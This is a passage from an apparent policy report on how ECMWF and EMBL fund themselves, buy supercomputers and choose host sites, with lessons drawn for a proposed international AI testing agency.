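The management fee is meant to cover support costs, such as the accountants, lawyers and computer specialists who serve the whole organisation. Without it, the member states would subsidise every outside project. The two programmes also paid £5.9 million towards computing, about a quarter of ECMWF's total when costs are divided this way.

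If both programmes ended, ECMWF would lose £70.7 million of income, but £41.4 million of contracts would end too. It would still have staff costing £16.5 million a year and no EU money to pay them. It would also lose the £7.0 million left over for shared costs, and it might have to absorb £5.9 million of computing if it could not shrink the machines or cancel the leases. Even if all those staff left at once, the lost £7.0 million and the computing would total £12.9 million, about a fifth of the member states' contributions. The states could probably find that much, but they would argue about it first.

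That could happen soon. The Copernicus agreement ends in December 2028 and the current phase of Destination Earth in June 2028. Destination Earth has always run in short phases, the first lasting 30 months from December 2021 and the second 24. On 1 February 2026 the European Commission confirmed another 24 months, and the councils of ECMWF and its two partner organisations endorsed the decision, according to *Destination Earth moves into Phase Three* (2026), an announcement by BELSPO, Belgium's federal science policy office. ECMWF's *Destination Earth moves into its third phase* describes plans to build a European AI model of the whole Earth system and to turn the digital twins into a lasting service, though two years is a short time to do that.

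The EU's research grants also depend on its next long-term budget. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded 49 of ECMWF's 66 active collaborative projects in 2025. The EU's member governments have agreed a partial position on the 2028 to 2034 programme, according to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034*. They want the EU, national or regional governments and private companies to share the running and evaluation of the programme's formal partnerships as well as the cost. Companies would probably ask for a say in an AI agency built around such a partnership.

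Outside money also exposes ECMWF to exchange-rate risk, since the states pay in pounds and the Commission pays in euros. To limit this risk, ECMWF signs the EU programmes' outside contracts in euros and pays many of their staff in Bonn in euros, but it does not use financial derivatives. It still lost £1.1 million to exchange rates in 2024.

### EMBL's many smaller funders

EMBL had an income of €373.6 million in 2025. Member and associate states contributed 44% of it, and external grants provided 19%, or €72.7 million. Another 29% was "other receipts", which include donations, conference fees, internal tax and revenue from the Heidelberg canteen.

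EMBL held 432 grants that year, of which 269 were for research and 140 for infrastructure. The European Commission provided 20% of the grant money, and the European Research Council, which the EU also funds, provided 18%. Wellcome, a British health charity, gave 17%, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave 15%. National research councils gave less. Britain's biology council, the BBSRC, gave 6%, and Germany's DFG gave 5%. These shares cover all of EMBL, including EMBL-EBI.

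This spread of funders makes EMBL harder for any one of them to pressure than ECMWF. The two EU sources together provided about €28 million, or 7% of EMBL's income, whereas Copernicus and Destination Earth provided 37% of ECMWF's. If the NIH stopped paying, EMBL would lose about €11 million, which would hurt but is only 3% of its income. Having many funders also creates a lot of paperwork, because the average grant brought in about €168,000 during the year and each funder has its own application forms, reports and deadlines.

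Grants suit experiments better than databases, because a research project can end when its money runs out, but biologists expect a public archive to stay online indefinitely. EMBL-EBI therefore gets some of its money through extra contributions from the UK, which hosts it. In 2025 the UK government paid EMBL €10.9 million on top of its ordinary contribution, partly for the second phase of a programme to expand EMBL-EBI's data infrastructure. This brought the UK's total to €34.6 million, more than Germany's €33.2 million, but gave it no additional votes on the Council.

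Under EMBL's agreement, the Council can turn down a member state's gift only if two thirds of the states voting find it inconsistent with EMBL's purposes, but gifts from anyone else need two-thirds approval. An AI agency might do better to require two-thirds approval for all gifts, because a member government that hosts a major AI company has interests of its own.

### Paying for machine learning

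By 2023, machine learning had begun to produce weather forecasts good enough to rival ECMWF's own, and ECMWF needed more money to work on it than it had budgeted. Its Council set aside £8.365 million from the 2022 surplus for a four-year project to speed up this work, including a collaboration with the member states.

The allocation was a modest £2.1 million or so a year, about 3% of states' contributions. It did not cover the full cost of ECMWF's AI model, AIFS. EuroHPC supplied much of the computing, and the model was trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF had produced with Copernicus money. Still, the allocation came at the right time, as ECMWF was running a first version of AIFS in 2023 and put two versions into regular service in 2025.

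The surplus was useful because the Council could spend it on something new without raising anyone's contribution or waiting for the next programme. At the end of each year, the Council decides whether to invest any leftover cash or return it to the members. ECMWF had £7.9 million left over in 2024 but £1.0 million in 2014, when a project of the same size would have taken eight years of such surpluses. A surplus can pay only for the start of a project, so after the four years ECMWF expects to continue the work by moving money from other activities.

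EMBL has received a large private donation for the same purpose from the Hector Foundation, a German charity. The money is for recruiting people who combine several disciplines, expanding AI infrastructure, and training. A donation can come faster than a five-year settlement and does not require every government to agree on the amount, but an organisation cannot plan on receiving one.

An AI agency should expect to face this problem much more often than either organisation does, and should not rely on luck to solve it. It could reserve perhaps a tenth of its budget in every programme and let the Director-General propose uses for the money. The Council would need to approve only how the money is used. Ten per cent of ECMWF's contributions would be about £6.3 million a year, three times what the machine-learning project received.

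### Pensions outlast the machines

ECMWF's largest debt is the pensions and retirement medical care it owes its staff. At the end of 2024, it valued these future payments at £347.6 million, five and a half times the member states' yearly contributions. It had £110.5 million invested to meet them, and the member states guarantee all the payments.

In its early decades ECMWF paid pensions out of each year's income, as many public bodies do. Since 2011 it has put aside enough each year to cover the pension rights staff earn that year, plus something towards the older debt. Its investments covered 15% of the total liability in 2014 and 32% in 2024.

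The size of the debt depends heavily on assumptions about the distant future. It fell by £34.5 million during 2024, mainly because the actuaries used a higher discount rate, which makes payments due in thirty years look smaller today. If they had assumed inflation one percentage point higher, the debt would have been about £71 million larger, which is more than a year of contributions. In 2014 the actuaries also found that they had been undervaluing the debt since at least 2011, and correcting the error added £9.3 million.

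An externally funded programme may last two years, but ECMWF may still be paying in 2070 for the pensions that staff earn while working on it. ECMWF's accounts put the whole pension cost for 2024, £15.3 million, under its core activities and none under the EU programmes, although the management fees may cover part of it. Before a new agency takes money for a short project, it should make sure the price includes the full cost of staff pensions.

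The agency should also invest money for each employee's pension from the first day. ECMWF did not start doing this until it was 36 years old, and its members are still paying for the pension obligations that had built up by then. The founding treaty should state what a member owes if it leaves. ECMWF's convention holds a departing state to commitments made before it leaves. These presumably include pensions, though the convention does not mention them.

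### Funding an AI agency

Treaty contributions would give an AI agency a dependable income, because members would owe their shares even in years when they disliked its findings. Under rules like ECMWF's, a government angry about a test of its leading company would have to keep paying for at least two years after giving notice of withdrawal. That is long enough to finish most evaluations and pay for much of a computer contract.

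An agency funded like ECMWF would not grow fast. At ECMWF's pace since 2014, contributions would take about 17 years to double in cash terms and more than 60 after inflation. If an agency's need for computing doubled every year, it would be eight times as large after three years, while contributions would have grown by about 13%. This is one organisation's record in a mature field, and governments frightened by AI might be far more generous. ECMWF's convention does not prevent a large increase if the double majority wants one. Still, the members voted for slow growth year after year, even as they praised the results and the EU offered to buy more of them. An agency that will need a large machine should secure the money for it at the start, when enthusiasm is highest.

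The founders could make the agency's start conditional on enough ratifications and funding. ECMWF's convention took effect only after ratification by two thirds of the signatories, including the host, which together had to provide at least 80% of planned contributions. EMBL's agreement required a simple majority of its founders, including the host, and 70% of contributions. Such thresholds prevent an organisation from opening with too little money, but they also let a large state block it by not ratifying. In a G7 agency with contributions based on national income and no cap, the United States could do this under either threshold. If each member's share were capped at 30%, the other six could meet EMBL's threshold without the United States, but only if all of them ratified.

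To grow faster, the agency would need money from other sources, and it would have to consider what a new funder gets in return. The European Commission has no vote on ECMWF's Council, but it decides how large Copernicus and Destination Earth will be and when they end, and its agreements specify the work. Its money has also changed what ECMWF does and where. In December 2024 ECMWF signed an agreement with the Commission to strengthen early warnings of dangerous weather in Africa, which is worthwhile but some way from forecasting for its members. More than a third of ECMWF's staff are now in its Bonn office, which concentrates on EU projects.

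This shouldn't be given too much weight, because the Council approved the work by the double majority, most of ECMWF's member states also belong to the EU, and more than half of the money goes to contractors. The states provided 33% of ECMWF's income in 2024, or 48% if those contracts and the internal tax are excluded. The Commission also wants much the same thing from ECMWF as the members do, which is good data about the atmosphere.

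An AI agency could not count on its funders to agree in this way. A defence ministry might pay for tests of one kind of danger and lose interest in the others. A foundation might favour a particular theory of what could go wrong. An AI company would have the clearest conflict of interest, because a failed test could stop a product launch. Because the field has few rich funders, one of them might also end up paying for most of the agency's researchers. The agency would then hesitate to annoy that funder, even if nobody gave it instructions.

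The simplest protection is to use members' contributions for whatever the agency cannot stop without losing its independence, including the computers for its tests, the people who run them and their pensions. ECMWF more or less does this. In 2024 it charged £17.8 million of computing costs to its core activities, well within what the states contributed. Outside funders can pay for research projects, training and extra processors that the agency could give up in a bad year. The agency might also limit any single outside funder to, say, a fifth of its income. EMBL would easily stay within that limit, but ECMWF gets far more than a fifth of its income from one outside funder.

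Companies could still pay for tests through compulsory fees. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees paid by the drug companies whose products it assesses. EU law fixes the charges, and a company cannot withdraw its fee because it dislikes the verdict. An AI agency's treaty could likewise set a fee for every model above a certain size, with no discount for companies that offered other help. The agency would need to treat free computing from those companies with the same suspicion as gifts of cash.

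## Buying a supercomputer

ECMWF buys a new supercomputer every four or five years, and each purchase takes about that long from the first enquiry to the first forecast. It is in the middle of a purchase now, and for the first time the tender gives more weight to AI than to physics-based forecasting.

### From Cray to Atos

In 1975 ECMWF had no computer of its own and rented time on a Control Data machine that would have needed 12 days to produce a ten-day forecast, according to ECMWF's *The critical role of high-performance computing in medium-range weather forecasting*. A Cray-1 cut this to five hours. ECMWF installed its own Cray-1 in 1978 and stayed with Cray, an American company, for almost two decades. It moved to Fujitsu in 1996, to IBM in the early 2000s, back to Cray in 2014 and to the French company Atos in 2022.

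The move to Fujitsu required the most rewriting. The Crays had a few powerful processors that shared one memory. Fujitsu's machine had 39 processors for computing, each with its own memory. Because the weather in one place affects the weather around it, the forecasting program had to pass results between these processors constantly, and ECMWF redesigned its software to do this. Its later machines have had far more processors, but their memory is also divided, so much of this work was still useful when ECMWF changed supplier again.

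The physics-based model now divides its work using MPI and OpenMP, two public standards that any serious manufacturer supports. ECMWF also tries to make AIFS, its AI weather model, run on as many kinds of hardware as possible, so that more companies can bid. An AI agency would need to do the same from the start, because programmers tune a lot of AI software for Nvidia's processors. If the agency's testing programs ran only on those processors, it could hold a tender every four years and still have to buy from Nvidia.

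Short contracts also help ECMWF switch suppliers, because even a supplier with a strong market position has to win the work again after four or five years. Cray's machines were in about 85% of the world's weather centres when ECMWF left Cray for Atos, according to The Next Platform.

During each change, the old and new machines run side by side for months. Staff move their programs to the new machine, compare the results and check that it can meet the forecast timetable. ECMWF produced all its operational forecasts on the Atos machine from 18 October 2022 and kept the Crays until after 1 November, according to slides it presented in October 2024.

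### What the contract covers

ECMWF normally gets its supercomputers through a service contract rather than buying the hardware outright. The supplier installs and maintains the machine, provides software and training, helps move ECMWF's programs to it, and removes the equipment when the contract ends. ECMWF (2024) described this arrangement in a request for information, a document for asking manufacturers what they could offer before the formal tender begins.

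ECMWF usually pays in equal annual amounts, to match its yearly budgets. The supplier has to pay for most of the hardware at the start, so part of what ECMWF pays covers the supplier's financing costs. In 2024, ECMWF asked manufacturers whether they could reduce these costs, for example by selling it the machine and agreeing to buy it back later.

ECMWF leaves no more than 30 minutes between finishing its main forecasts and the time it has promised to send them out. Its support terms require the supplier to have someone working on a software failure within an hour, at any time of day or night. That person must know ECMWF's system well, so an ordinary helpdesk would not be enough.

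An AI agency that tested products before launch could use similar terms. If its computer broke down, a company waiting for a test result to release its product would be quick to blame the agency, so the agency would need a supplier that had promised to fix the machine.

### The Atos purchase

The process that led to Atos began in June 2017, when ECMWF issued a request for information (ECMWF, 2017). According to Hawkins and Weger in *HPC2020*, the Council approved a business case that December and raised the supercomputing budget by about 75%, to pay for a four-year service contract and part of the electricity. This is far more than the 17% increase shown in ECMWF's accounts between 2014 and 2024, but the accounts figure covers all computing and is adjusted for inflation.

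ECMWF mainly wanted the money for its ensemble of about 50 forecasts. It planned to reduce the distance between the ensemble's grid points from 18 km to about 9 km, which required much more computing, and it wanted all of that capacity from the first day. Earlier contracts had often begun with a smaller machine and a planned upgrade halfway through. In 2016, for example, Cray upgraded ECMWF's two machines by replacing every processor board, under a $36 million contract that R&D World reported.

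The tender ran from November 2018 to March 2019. ECMWF fixed its budget in advance and looked for the most performance it could buy. It measured performance with two benchmarks that involved no machine learning, one based on the daily forecast and the other on a typical load of research jobs.

ECMWF assessed the bids on committed performance, the implementation plan, flexibility and risks, technical quality, environmental impact, service and support, and price. A subgroup of its Technical Advisory Committee reviewed the choice, and the Council approved the four-year contract, worth over €80 million, at its meeting on 10 and 11 December 2019.

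Atos promised about five times the sustained performance of the Crays for 75% more money, or a little under three times as much computing per euro. Sustained performance means speed on ECMWF's own programs. It is a much better basis for a contract than peak speed, the theoretical maximum, which even a machine's owner can find hard to establish. ECMWF has put the Atos machine's peak at more than 26 petaflops in one document and more than 40 in another.

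Hawkins and Weger describe five rounds of acceptance tests. Atos first had to assemble much of the machine in its factory, where ECMWF tested it for five days. After delivery, ECMWF repeated the functional tests to find anything that had broken in transit or that Atos had not fixed. In the third round, users got access while Atos added the remaining parts and showed that the machine was available enough of the time. The fourth round was a 30-day trial under operational conditions, and the fifth was a longer reliability test, during which ECMWF sent test forecasts to outside users.

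ECMWF also installed a test system of 60 nodes, or individual servers, in Reading in March 2020. Programmers could start adapting their software on it while builders were still converting a tobacco factory in Bologna into the data centre that would house the other 7,900 or so nodes.

### Why it started late and will finish later

The Atos machine was due to take over in September 2021 and run until autumn 2025, but it was 13 months late. The most likely causes are the pandemic and the data centre. ECMWF had tied the machine's schedule to the data centre's, and Hawkins and Weger warned in 2020 that COVID-19 might delay the whole programme. ECMWF could keep forecasting because the Crays were still running in Reading.

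The contract now runs to the end of October 2027, about a year beyond the four years of service that began in October 2022. The extra year is probably an extension, which ECMWF's contracts usually allow after the first four years.

AMD launched the processors in the Atos machine in summer 2019, after the bids had closed, so Atos had apparently offered a product that was not yet on general sale. Even so, the processors were already three years old when ECMWF moved its forecasts to them, and they will be eight when the contract ends.

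The contract did let ECMWF add newer equipment, with options for more nodes, storage or GPUs, although in early 2020 nobody had yet shown that an AI model could compete with ECMWF's forecasts. By October 2024 the machine had 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs, which ECMWF used to train AIFS and run it four times a day before its official launch. The Council had also approved money for more GPUs, and the machine now has two generations of them. An AI agency could include similar options for equipment it cannot yet see a use for, since they cost little to include in the original contract but a lot to negotiate later, when the supplier has no competition.

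### Replacing the Atos machine

The table compares the two purchases. Dates in the last column from December 2026 onwards are ECMWF's plans.

| Step | Atos machine | Its replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | June 2017 | March 2024 |
| Tender published | November 2018 | 17 October 2025 |
| Bids due | March 2019 | 18 February 2026 |
| Contract | Approved December 2019 | Starts 17 December 2026 |
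| New machine takes over | October 2022, planned for September 2021 | About November 2027 |
| Service ends | October 2027, planned for autumn 2025 | 31 October 2032 |

In March 2024 ECMWF expected the Council to approve a contract in mid-2026. By that October it did not expect to publish the tender until mid-2026, but the tender came out sooner, in October 2025. According to the tender notice, ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025), the contract is due to start about six months later than originally planned.

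ECMWF had announced neither a winner nor a price by September 2026. At its June meeting, the Council discussed how much computing ECMWF would need and what might happen if it fell short, according to ECMWF (2026). ECMWF publicly appealed to governments to invest in the machine that same month, four months after the bids closed, so the money may not have been settled. The Council meets twice a year, and a contract starting in mid-December would fit a decision at the winter meeting, as with Atos.

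The plan leaves about ten months between the start of the new contract and the end of the present one. Last time, ECMWF and Atos allowed 20 months and needed 33. The data centre already exists this time, which removes the largest cause of delay, but both machines will have to share it during the changeover. The Atos machine uses about 40 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 4.6 megawatts. The site can draw 10 megawatts, or 8 if it keeps one unit of its backup equipment in reserve. A large new machine could easily need more than the remaining 3.4 to 5.4 megawatts.

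ECMWF has prepared for this in two ways. Its advance notice to suppliers, *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)*, describes installing the new clusters in phases during 2027. ECMWF can also extend the Atos contract by a month or a quarter at a time, so it will not have to pay for another year of old hardware if the new supplier is six weeks late.

### Separate parts for physics and AI

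The new machine will have groups of nodes, or partitions, for different work. Four identical partitions will run the physics-based model, probably on conventional processors, although ECMWF leaves that choice to the bidders. Each will have some general-purpose nodes beside it for preparing data and interactive work.

Two further partitions will use GPUs to produce the daily AI forecasts, run machine-learning research experiments and train small and medium-sized models. Both must be in Bologna, but they must not share an interconnect (the fast network that joins the nodes), because one fault could then stop both.

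The last partition is for large-scale training. All its nodes must be on one interconnect so that they can train a single model together. ECMWF expects to split its machine-learning capacity about evenly between this partition and the two mixed ones. The supplier can install the training partition in Bologna, in another data centre or in a public cloud. If it is in Bologna, it will also serve as a backup for the daily AI forecasts. If it is elsewhere, it will have its own storage and no direct access to the file systems in Bologna.

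This division separates work with a deadline from work that can wait, and an AI agency could split its tests from its safety research in the same way. It would also need a secrecy rule, because a company might let the agency test its weights in a guarded building but would be very unlikely to let it copy them to a rival's cloud.

The Atos machine's design would suit an agency that runs many small jobs. The machine has about a million processor cores, and jobs that need fewer than 8,000 of them use 90% of ECMWF's capacity. ECMWF was therefore able to split the machine into four independent clusters, and if one fails, it can run the forecasts on the others. An agency training a frontier model would lose this protection, because all the processors would have to work together on the same job.

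### How ECMWF compares bids

In *ITT380 Benchmarking* (2025), ECMWF explains how it proposed to combine the results of several speed tests into one number. Each test compares the new machine with a reference machine, usually ECMWF's current one, so a score of 2 means twice as fast.

The physics score combines two results. F_res measures how quickly one partition completes a large batch of research runs. F_tc measures whether the machine can finish a set of operational runs on time, and an average of exactly one hour for each stage gives a score of 1.5. ECMWF combines them as a harmonic mean:

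F_sim = 2 / (1/F_res + 1/F_tc)

A harmonic mean favours balanced scores. A machine that scored 3 on research and 1 on operations would get 1.5, whereas the ordinary average would be 2. To qualify, a bid must have a physics score of at least 1.5.

The AI score combines F_train, for training AIFS at a grid spacing of about 4 km, and F_inf, for producing 100 AI forecasts at once:

F_AI = √(F_train × F_inf)

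The inference test also takes account of how many GPUs the bidder uses. A machine that finishes in the same time with half as many GPUs gets twice the score, since the others could do something else. The final score is

F = F_sim^α × F_AI^(1−α)

ECMWF expected to set α between 0.2 and 0.3. If it chose 0.25, a machine with a physics score of 1.5 and an AI score of 4 would get a final score of about 3.1. One with a physics score of 3 and an AI score of 2 would get about 2.2. Bidders therefore have a strong reason to meet the minimum for physics and spend the rest of the money on AI. In the 2018 tender, the whole performance score depended on physics.

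Bidders can also speed up the programs, but *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* (2025), a set of ECMWF's written answers to bidders, does not allow changes that make the forecasts less accurate. Repeated runs with the same settings must also give results that are identical down to the last digit. Otherwise, staff could not easily tell whether a strange forecast came from the weather, a bug or a faulty chip. ECMWF published the first version of the benchmark in July 2025 and planned new ones each month until October.

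ECMWF made every accepted change to its code available to all bidders, so a company that found a way to speed up the code could not use it in its bid without sharing it with its rivals. This gave companies less reason to spend months on improvements, but ECMWF wanted the gains to come from better hardware. ECMWF also kept any improvements the companies did make, whoever won. It accepted changes until two weeks before the tender and then froze the code.

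A bidder can take part without owning a full-sized machine by running single copies of the programs and promising a speed for the complete system. ECMWF then tests the promise by running all the copies together before it accepts the machine.

### A benchmark for an AI agency

ECMWF's method would suit an AI agency because it measures useful work and doesn't require a particular chip. The agency could time a fixed set of safety tests on a large open-weight model, along with a training run of the size its researchers normally use. It would also need an equivalent of ECMWF's rule on forecast accuracy, because a bidder could, for example, speed up the model by storing its weights less precisely, which might change the answers the agency wants to measure.

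Bit-identical results would be especially useful if a test could delay a company's product, because the company could repeat the run and get the same answer. They are harder to guarantee for large AI models, whose output can change slightly with the number of requests a GPU processes at once. In August 2025, ECMWF was still working out how to check the output of its own AI benchmarks. The agency could require repeated runs to agree within a stated margin instead of matching exactly.

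The agency would also have to keep its real tests secret, since AI companies could train their models to pass them. It could instead give bidders invented questions that take as much computing as the real ones. ECMWF does something similar in its training benchmark, where bidders receive 150 gigabytes of data and use ECMWF's tools to expand it into a set of tens of terabytes.

The benchmark will go out of date much faster in AI than in physics. ECMWF had already changed the design of AIFS between its request for information in 2024 and its benchmark in 2025. The larger version in the benchmark has a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier language model, and it must represent everything ECMWF will do with the machine until 2032. An agency should therefore include some tests of basic operations, such as moving data between processors, that any future model is likely to need.

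### Smaller orders for servers and disks

EMBL-EBI can buy disks and servers in smaller batches as its archive grows, and retire the old ones gradually, because it has no single machine to replace every five years. It can also tender for services separately, as EMBL did in 2016 when it chose three cloud companies at once. A bad order would affect only part of the system, and the institute could choose another supplier for the next order.

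ECMWF buys its ordinary servers in a similar way. It opened a tender, *Framework for Procurement of Server Hardware and Support Services* (2025), on 1 August 2025 and gave suppliers until 8 October to register. A framework agreement settles the general terms in advance, so the buyer can place later orders without holding a full tender each time. ECMWF expected to sign one with five to ten suppliers (ECMWF, 2025). At the time, its clouds ran on servers made by Dell and HPE.

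An AI agency could buy most of its storage, office computers and test servers through a framework like this. It could also buy GPUs this way if each job fitted on one or a few servers. But a large training cluster needs a single tender, because one supplier must be responsible for making thousands of processors work together.

### Chips that age during the tender

If ECMWF keeps to its timetable, the new machine will enter service three years and eight months after the request for information. Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI processors about once a year, so it could release one or two generations in the 20 months between the deadline for bids and the start of service, and five more before the contract ends.

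Part of the delay is easy to avoid. ECMWF's bidders promise a level of performance and can offer chips still in development, as Atos apparently did, so the hardware need not be as old as the bid. At ECMWF, a contract that is not ready for one Council meeting may have to wait six months for the next. The agency's council could prevent such waits by approving a budget and a minimum performance in advance and letting the director sign any contract that met them.

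Phased delivery deals with more of the problem. Suppose that computing per euro doubles every two years and an agency has enough money at the start for a machine that does 1 unit of work a year. If it spends everything at the start, it gets 5 units over five years. If it spends half at the start and half after two years, it gets 0.5 units a year for two years and 1.5 units a year for the next three, or 5.5 units in total. This is only 10% more work, but the machine is 50% more powerful at the end of the five years, and the newer half can stay in use for longer.

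Waiting pays off only if prices fall. If the second half of the money bought no more than the first, the total would be 4 units, a fifth less than with a single purchase. The 2026 memory shortage shows that prices don't always fall. AI data centres have bought so much memory that it has become scarce and expensive. Supercomputers need a lot of it, and the Atos machine has more than twice as much as the Crays it replaced.

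Bids to ECMWF were due during this shortage. If its budget is fixed, as it was in 2018, higher memory prices will probably mean a slower machine. Bidders may also have raised their prices in case memory costs even more by 2027. Phased delivery would let ECMWF buy some of the memory later, and the option to extend the Atos contract would let it wait a few months if deliveries were late, but neither would help much if the shortage lasted for years.

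Pricing the later phases is a separate problem. ECMWF acknowledged in 2024 that a supplier may get special prices for a large first order but not for later additions, and that nobody can reliably fix the price of a future generation of hardware. It asked manufacturers how they would show that an upgrade was still good value. An AI agency could tie the price to a published market rate, or keep the right to buy the later phases from another supplier. It could also ask for credit for the old processors, which might still have resale value.

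Renting the training capacity is another way to keep up, because the cloud company bears the risk of owning old chips. The agency could move to newer ones every year or two if its contract allowed, but it would be exposed to any chip shortage.

### Few suppliers, and one government behind the chips

Bull and HPE win much of the public supercomputing work in Europe. In 2026 EuroHPC chose Bull for a machine in Sweden (EuroHPC JU, 2026) and HPE for one in Germany (w.media, *HammerHAI Europe's new AI supercomputer*, 2026). It also gave Bull the €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI in Finland (Helenius, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, 2026). HPE owns Cray, a former ECMWF supplier, and Bull is the former Atos business that built ECMWF's current machine.

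The French government has since renationalised Bull, according to *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026). This may make Bull a safer supplier for a five-year contract, but it creates a conflict of interest if Bull bids, because France is a member of ECMWF and would vote on whether to give its own company the contract. An AI agency's treaty should prevent a state from voting on a contract when it owns one of the bidders.

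Competing builders can also depend on the same parts suppliers. Atos built ECMWF's machine with AMD processors, storage from DataDirect Networks and a network from Mellanox, which Nvidia now owns. HPE's machine in Germany uses Nvidia's processors and network. An agency could receive bids from three builders and find that all of them rely on the same chip. An extension option gives the agency time if that chip is late, and it can accept a different chip if its programs run on more than one make.

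Nvidia and AMD are American, so the US government can decide who gets their most advanced chips. In January 2025 it published a rule that would have given 18 allies almost unrestricted access and limited sales to most other countries. Eleven of ECMWF's 23 member states, including Austria, Portugal and Switzerland, were not among the 18. The government withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

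Under a rule like that, a treaty body's choice of site could determine whether it got its computer. Italy, which hosts ECMWF's data centre, was among the 18. The members share the computer, so a licence that let the chips into Italy but restricted which nationalities could use them would be almost as harmful as a refusal.

Phased delivery increases the risk from export controls, because the rules may change before the later phases arrive. An agency that feared new controls would do better to take delivery early, even if that meant using older chips. Off-premises capacity helps if the cloud company already has the processors in a country the agency can use, although the US could also restrict remote access. In 2024 ECMWF asked manufacturers whether they could host a machine in one of its member states, and an AI agency should make that a requirement. Its contract should also make the supplier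 responsible for export licences. If a government refuses a licence, the agency should be able to cancel without penalty or accept different chips of equal performance.

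## Choosing a host country and sharing the machine among members

A supercomputer needs a building, several megawatts of electricity and a government willing to host it. At ECMWF and EMBL, a host state often supplies some or all of this, so the organisation needs less money from the other members. The host hopes for skilled jobs, visiting scientists and some prestige. It collects little tax, because treaty bodies pay no direct taxes and their staff pay income tax to the organisation itself.

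### How the data centre went to Bologna

ECMWF's first host was the United Kingdom. Under ECMWF's *Headquarters Agreement* (1997), which it and the UK government signed in 1977, the government provided land and buildings in Reading free of charge and kept ownership of them. If ECMWF needed more space, the government would try to help it extend the buildings, but ECMWF would pay.

By the mid-2010s the Reading site was too small for the next generation of supercomputers. The UK proposed alternatives in 2015, but ECMWF's Council found them technically and financially inadequate. This account comes from Italy, a rival bidder, in the bill to ratify its hosting agreement, Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione dell'Accordo tra il Governo della Repubblica italiana* (2017).

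The Council then held a competition among the member states and received seven bids from five countries. The UK offered Exeter, Slough and Reading, according to GÉANT, the European research network, and the other bids came from Finland, Iceland, Italy and Luxembourg. An independent panel recommended Bologna. In March 2017 the Council told the Director-General to negotiate with Italy, but kept a Finnish site in reserve in case the talks failed. Keeping a reserve was sensible because a host that has already won has little reason to improve its terms. The Council approved the agreement that June.

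Italy budgeted €40 million to convert part of a former tobacco factory owned by the Emilia-Romagna region for ECMWF. It also promised to pay ECMWF €4 million a year from 2019, and the bill sets no end date. After ten years, these payments will equal the conversion budget. Each annual payment is about half of what ECMWF spent on water, gas and electricity in 2024.

An agency comparing offers should look at the price of electricity as closely as the price of the building. ECMWF's current machine uses 40 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a price 5 cents lower per kilowatt-hour would save €2 million a year. The savings would equal the cost of the Bologna building after 20 years, or after 10 if the machine used twice as much electricity.

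The Italian offer also left room for growth. The site has a 10-megawatt power supply, compared with 5.6 megawatts in Reading, and ECMWF (2017) reported that the supply could later double. ECMWF can ask for an adjoining area at any time until June 2033. An AI agency should get similar options on space and power before it signs, while other countries are still competing to host it.

Italy meant to finish the building by mid-2019, but the contractors didn't start until December 2018. According to Dell'Acqua, Thomas and colleagues in *ECMWF's new data centre in Italy*, the region handed over part of the site in June 2021, construction ended later that year, and the handover involved 7,685 documents. The new machine took over the forecasts in October 2022, more than five years after the Council had approved the move.

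Italy got few ECMWF jobs for its money. The Council's 2017 resolution limited the Bologna staff to 20, all of them running the data centre, and required another Council decision to change that number. The limit probably reassured members who feared that the headquarters would move to Bologna too. By 2025 Bologna had 51 staff, so the building still cost almost €800,000 per job.

The region was turning the tobacco factory into a science campus called the Tecnopolo. ECMWF was the first big tenant, and the EuroHPC supercomputer Leonardo and a data centre for Italy's nuclear physics institute were to follow. A regional councillor predicted 2,500 direct and indirect jobs in the area within two years, according to Invest in Emilia-Romagna, though that agency's job is to promote the region. ECMWF also benefited from its neighbours, since it later trained its AI weather model on Leonardo.

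### Brexit and the third site in Bonn

Britain remained a member of ECMWF after leaving the EU, but ECMWF said in 2020 that it had to move EU-funded activities such as Copernicus to a place compatible with EU funding policies. It held another competition, and The Independent reported that nine countries were competing for up to 250 jobs. The assessors were experts and representatives of member states that had not bid. An AI agency could copy this rule to stop governments from judging their own bids.

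ECMWF's Council chose Bonn on 9 December 2020. The *Agreement between the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (ECMWF, 2024), signed in December 2022, sets out Germany's terms. ECMWF opened temporary offices inside the German environment ministry in September 2021 and planned to have 130 staff in Bonn by the end of 2023, according to ECMWF (2021). It had 222 staff there in 2025. Britain rejoined Copernicus in January 2024, but by then ECMWF had committed to Bonn.

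| Site | Staff in 2025 | What the host provides | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 305 | Free land and buildings since the 1970s | £93 million headquarters for up to 300 people, due in 2027 |
| Bonn | 222 | Rent-free campus, with maintenance and five years of running costs | Offices for up to 360 people, due in spring 2027 |
| Bologna | 51 | Free data centre and €4 million a year | Expansion space on request until 2033 |

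The UK science ministry is paying for the new Reading headquarters (Banks, 2025, *Construction begins on new £93m European weather-forecasting headquarters*). The government had renewed its offer to build it by the day after the Bonn decision (University of Reading, 2020, *UK Government renews offer to build new ECMWF headquarters*). The timing suggests that Britain was worried about losing more of ECMWF. It could have vetoed moving the headquarters, but it could not stop individual jobs from leaving. Germany has set aside land for another 180 people, so the Bonn campus could eventually hold 540, almost as many as ECMWF employs in total.

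If an AI agency relied on money from the EU, or from any single government, the funder's rules could determine where its staff worked. The agency should settle its main source of outside funding before it picks a site. Otherwise it may need a second site a few years later.

### Hinxton and EMBL's other sites

EMBL-EBI moved to Hinxton from EMBL's headquarters in Heidelberg in the 1990s. It shares a campus owned by the charity Wellcome with the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome-sequencing centre. The UK has paid for much of EMBL-EBI's growth. In 2011 it committed £75 million to expand the data infrastructure and add a building, and its extra €10.9 million in 2025 was partly for the same purpose.

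The institute rents data-centre space elsewhere, so it depends less on a single building than ECMWF does on its data centre in Bologna. But it has to pay for that space, whereas Italy provides ECMWF's data centre free of charge.

EMBL placed some of its other sites next to equipment it could not easily have afforded. Its Hamburg site uses the X-ray source at DESY, a German physics laboratory, and its Grenoble site is beside international X-ray and neutron sources. An AI agency could likewise put its researchers next to a national supercomputer and use some of its computing time, but the agency would still need its own machines for confidential work.

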